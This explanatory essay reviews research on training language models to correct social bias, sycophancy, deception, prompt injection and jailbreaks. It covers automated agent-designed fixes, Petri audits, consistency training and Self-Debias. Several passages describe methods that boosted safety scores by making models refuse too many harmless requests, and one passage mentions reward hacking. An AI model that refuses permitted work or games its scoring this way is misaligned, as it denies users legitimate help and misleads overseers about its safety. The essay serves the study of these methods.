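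In a real example involving sycophancy, the best method closed 67.7 percent of the gap on one test and 33.3 percent on another, but its combined score was only 26.4 percent. With three tests, that score implies that the method closed about 8 percent of the gap on the third. An ordinary average would have been about 36 percent and would have hidden most of this weakness.

### The correction for social bias

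For social bias, the agents had to stop a person's group from influencing what Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, wrote about them. Two of the scored tests asked for reference letters and professional biographies, and measured whether the model gave men and women different degrees of agency, meaning how far a text presents someone as leading and achieving. The remaining material tested for racial stereotypes and drew partly on Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment.

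In the August version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents proposed 170 methods, and the best one closed 60 percent of the gap on the combined score. This figure is probably a little too high because the best of many noisy results tends to include some luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge about their scores in general.

In the hidden test, models had to produce a scene with two people, using occupations from the 2018 coreference study by Zhao and colleagues. The score is the share of scenes that treat the two people even-handedly. Although both the format and the occupations were new, the top-ranked method still did better than the untrained model. The researchers then applied a leading method to a Phi model with 14 billion weights, and it improved too. They plot these scores without printing the values, so the results show the direction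 of transfer but not an exact transfer ratio.

They also used Petri, an automated auditing tool. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a new scenario and held a conversation of one, three or five turns with the corrected model. Another copy rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. The corrected models did better for almost every fault and conversation length, but the paper gives no separate figure for social bias, so it could be one of the exceptions. For the faults that improved, the Petri audit is stronger evidence than the hidden test, because the researchers had used the hidden test to choose which method to audit.

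A better score on the training tests didn't always mean a better audit. For deception, the untrained model had an average audit rating of 7.5, where higher is worse. The method near the bottom of the leaderboard raised the rating to 8.1, while one from the middle lowered it to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7. The difference between the last two could easily be chance. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a method from the middle and to 2.1 with the winner. Methods that improved all the tests moderately therefore produced most of the transfer, and further gains on those tests added little.

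All the social bias tests concerned what a model writes about people. A model that describes men and women more equally in letters might still rank their job applications differently.

### The cost in general ability

The social bias correction lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 5 points. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell after the correction for each of the ten faults. For five of the faults, not including social bias, they fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

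None of these losses disqualified a method, because the rule was lenient. A method failed only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the trained model's accuracy lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 problems and an accuracy of 75 percent, each interval extends about 6 points either way, so a loss of nearly 12 points can pass. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and state that the rule excludes a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Since both models answer the same problems, comparing their answers problem by problem would detect smaller losses.

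Anthropic announced that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support. The paper's August abstract describes the methods as "preserving general capability", and the revised abstract adds the qualifier "largely".

The corrections also used little data. The typical social bias method used only about 300 training examples, the fewest for any of the ten faults, on models with 2 to 7 billion weights. Methods with more examples did not score higher, which is encouraging for a developer with little data. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives extensive later training on other tasks. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a suppressed ability returned quickly with further training, which suggests that the improvement might not last.

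One experiment used a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 devised about 2,400 training examples to correct ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected version scored 65 percent on the combined Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. The combined score doesn't show how either version treats different groups of people.

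### Tuning on a single test

Chen and colleagues checked whether the variety of tests mattered by giving one team of agents a single prompt-injection test. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests, which the team had not seen, the gap widened by 11.9 percent and narrowed by 2.0 percent, giving transfer ratios of −0.17 and 0.03. When the agents had to improve scores on all three tests, the best method reached a combined score of 79 percent and also improved the score on the hidden test, in which the model works as an agent with tools.

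That comparison involved only one team, so the researchers ran a larger version on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training. Each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different test. The median agent's best method closed 69.3, 24.2 or 79.2 percent of the gap, depending on the test. But on three tests that a team had not used, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. For every team, one of those three scores rose and two fell.

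These experiments are among the clearest demonstrations of a local correction in any current model, but neither covered social bias. A correction for biased reference letters might carry over to biographies even if the agents never worked on them, because both are short accounts of someone's career. The experiments also changed the number and variety of tests together. Three nearly identical tests might be little better than one, but Chen and colleagues did not try using similar tests.

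### Shortcuts that pass every test

Adding tests doesn't help against a shortcut that works on all of them, and refusing more requests is the obvious candidate. In two of the teams working on a single jailbreak test, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed more of the gap than permitted methods did. They closed 80.1 percent compared with 28.6 percent on one test, and 95.2 percent compared with 43.1 percent on the other.

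The same thing happened when agents spent a week working on ten faults at once in two open models, with 32 and 72 billion weights. The faults included deception and hateful content but not unequal treatment of groups. In the smaller model, the best permitted correction scored 21.6, while one that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal scored 48.0. Refusal was a reason for 69 of 73 rejections in that model and 84 of 90 in the larger one. None of the ten safety measures penalised refusal, so these runs needed separate checks for it.

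A model trained to correct bias could exploit a similar weakness by making every reference letter equally bland. The scored set therefore needs at least one test that such a model would fail, such as a check that letters still reflect the candidates' different achievements.

The winning method for deception deals with this problem in its training data. It was meant to stop a model from repeating a false statement that a user had planted in the prompt. Training the model to ignore such statements could also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions, so the method paired prompts that were identical except that the planted statement was false in one and true in the other. The model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. A bias correction could likewise pair questions where a person's group is irrelevant with similar questions where it matters. This might reduce over-correction,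 though the study did not test it.

### Rewarding the same answer with and without a cue

The choice of training objective also made a large difference. In another experiment on sycophancy, agents limited to ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0 percent of the gap, even though some of them could create any training examples they wanted. Agents that could also use a KL term, which keeps the model's predictions close to those of a frozen copy of itself, reached 18.7 percent, and agents with no restrictions reached 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from a single run and covers only the scored tests, so the experiment does not show which objectives transferred best.

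One way to use such a term is consistency training, where the model learns to respond to a prompt with an irrelevant cue as it would without it. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In the first, the original model answers a clean prompt x, and training then makes that answer y more likely for the version with the cue, x′:

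L_answers = −log p_θ(y | x′)

The second version works on the activations. If h is the model's activation at one layer and one word position, and h₀ is the original model's activation at the same place, the loss is

L_activations = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

The average covers all layers, but only the words at the end of the prompt that x and x′ share.

To reduce sycophancy, the researchers trained the model on three collections of multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then tested it on a fourth, MMLU. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model resisted the suggestion and, for comparison, its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

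| Model | Resisted: before | Answers | Activations | Accuracy: before | Answers | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Training on answers closed about a third of the gap in the two Gemma models and 23 percent in Gemini, with little effect on accuracy. Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4 percent when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-turbo instead of its own. The correction carried over to new questions, but training and testing used the same kind of cue.

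The jailbreak test included some disguises that the training had not. In Gemini, training on answers reduced the success rate of attacks on one test from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. It also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, with the share falling from 98.1 to 73.1 percent on one set. The researchers expect that adding such requests to the training would limit this side effect. Training on activations had a much smaller side effect, but 52.2 percent of attacks still succeeded.

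The two versions also changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers made the answers to the two prompts more alike but moved their activations further apart. A model that answers consistently may therefore still distinguish the two prompts internally, as Tripathy and Buckmann found for names in mortgage applications.

Irpan and colleagues did not test social bias. Kondapally and colleagues used a similar method to correct dialect bias, training a model to score both versions of a tweet alike. The correction did not transfer reliably to side-by-side comparisons, so consistency between two inputs in one format evidently doesn't guarantee consistency in another.

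### When consistency entrenches a fault

Consistency training depends on the model answering the clean prompt well. If that answer is faulty, the training spreads the fault to more prompts. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in the jailbreak experiment by keeping only the cases in which the model had refused the undisguised request.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave models one of four faults and then applied consistency training. The training weakened some faults, including reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but strengthened others, especially sycophancy. They attribute the difference to which behaviour stays stable under the variations used in training. A fault that appears in only some versions of a prompt tends to disappear, while one that appears in most becomes more firmly established.

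This seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who reduced sycophancy with the same general approach. The choice of variations could explain the difference. Irpan and colleagues compared prompts with and without the user's opinion, so a model that changed its answer to agree with the user was inconsistent. If every version of a prompt contains the opinion, a model can agree each time and still be consistent.

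The same choice would matter for social bias. Suppose a model recommends the male engineer in seven out of ten phrasings of a question. Training it to answer all ten phrasings alike could make it recommend him in all ten, whereas training it to give the same recommendation when the two names are swapped would work against the bias, because a preference for the man would count as an inconsistency.

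Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and retesting the model afterwards. Other language models graded many of their tests, and the faults they studied were artificial, so a bias a model picked up from ordinary text may behave differently.

### Correcting the reasoning step by step

*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) aims for even improvement across training examples instead of across tests. The method is for models that write out their reasoning. After writing one stereotyped step, such a model can go on to justify it. When the researchers forced models to begin with a stereotyped step, the models wrote a word like "wait" or "but" in 11.8 to 32.6 percent of cases, yet usually still reached the biased conclusion.

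The training has three stages. The model first learns to write an unbiased answer, both from the question alone and after seeing a biased draft. It then learns to prefer an unbiased continuation to a biased one from the point where the stereotype appears, which leaves the sound steps before it unchanged. For each example, r measures how far training has raised the probability of the unbiased continuation relative to the biased one. A further term rewards evenness across a batch of B examples:

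J = (r₁ + … + r_B)² / [B · (r₁² + … + r_B²)]

If four examples have values of 2, 2, 2 and 2, J is 1. If they have values of 8, 0, 0 and 0, the total is the same but J is 0.25. Like the geometric mean, J discourages improving the easy cases while neglecting the hard ones. But the examples can all have the same format, so improving evenly across them doesn't provide the variety that different tests do.

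In the third stage, the model revises its own biased answers to unlabelled questions and trains on the final version of each answer that has stopped changing. This saves labelling, but relying on consistency has the weakness that Africa and Mani describe, since an answer can be stable and still biased.

After training with 20,000 labelled examples and two rounds of self-improvement, the model scored higher on most fairness tests than Qwen3-8B, the strongest uncorrected model in the comparison. It scored 97.0 against 95.2 on BBQ, 71.2 against 68.8 on a version of CrowS-Pairs, and 65.8 against 52.2 on a test based on credit data. The two were about equal on a toxicity test. Feng and colleagues group their benchmarks into fairness and general ability but don't separate formats the model had practised from new ones, so the higher scores alone don't show transfer. The corrected model also scored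 93.1 against 83.7 on ARC-C, a set of science questions unrelated to social bias, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from being better at answering test questions in general.
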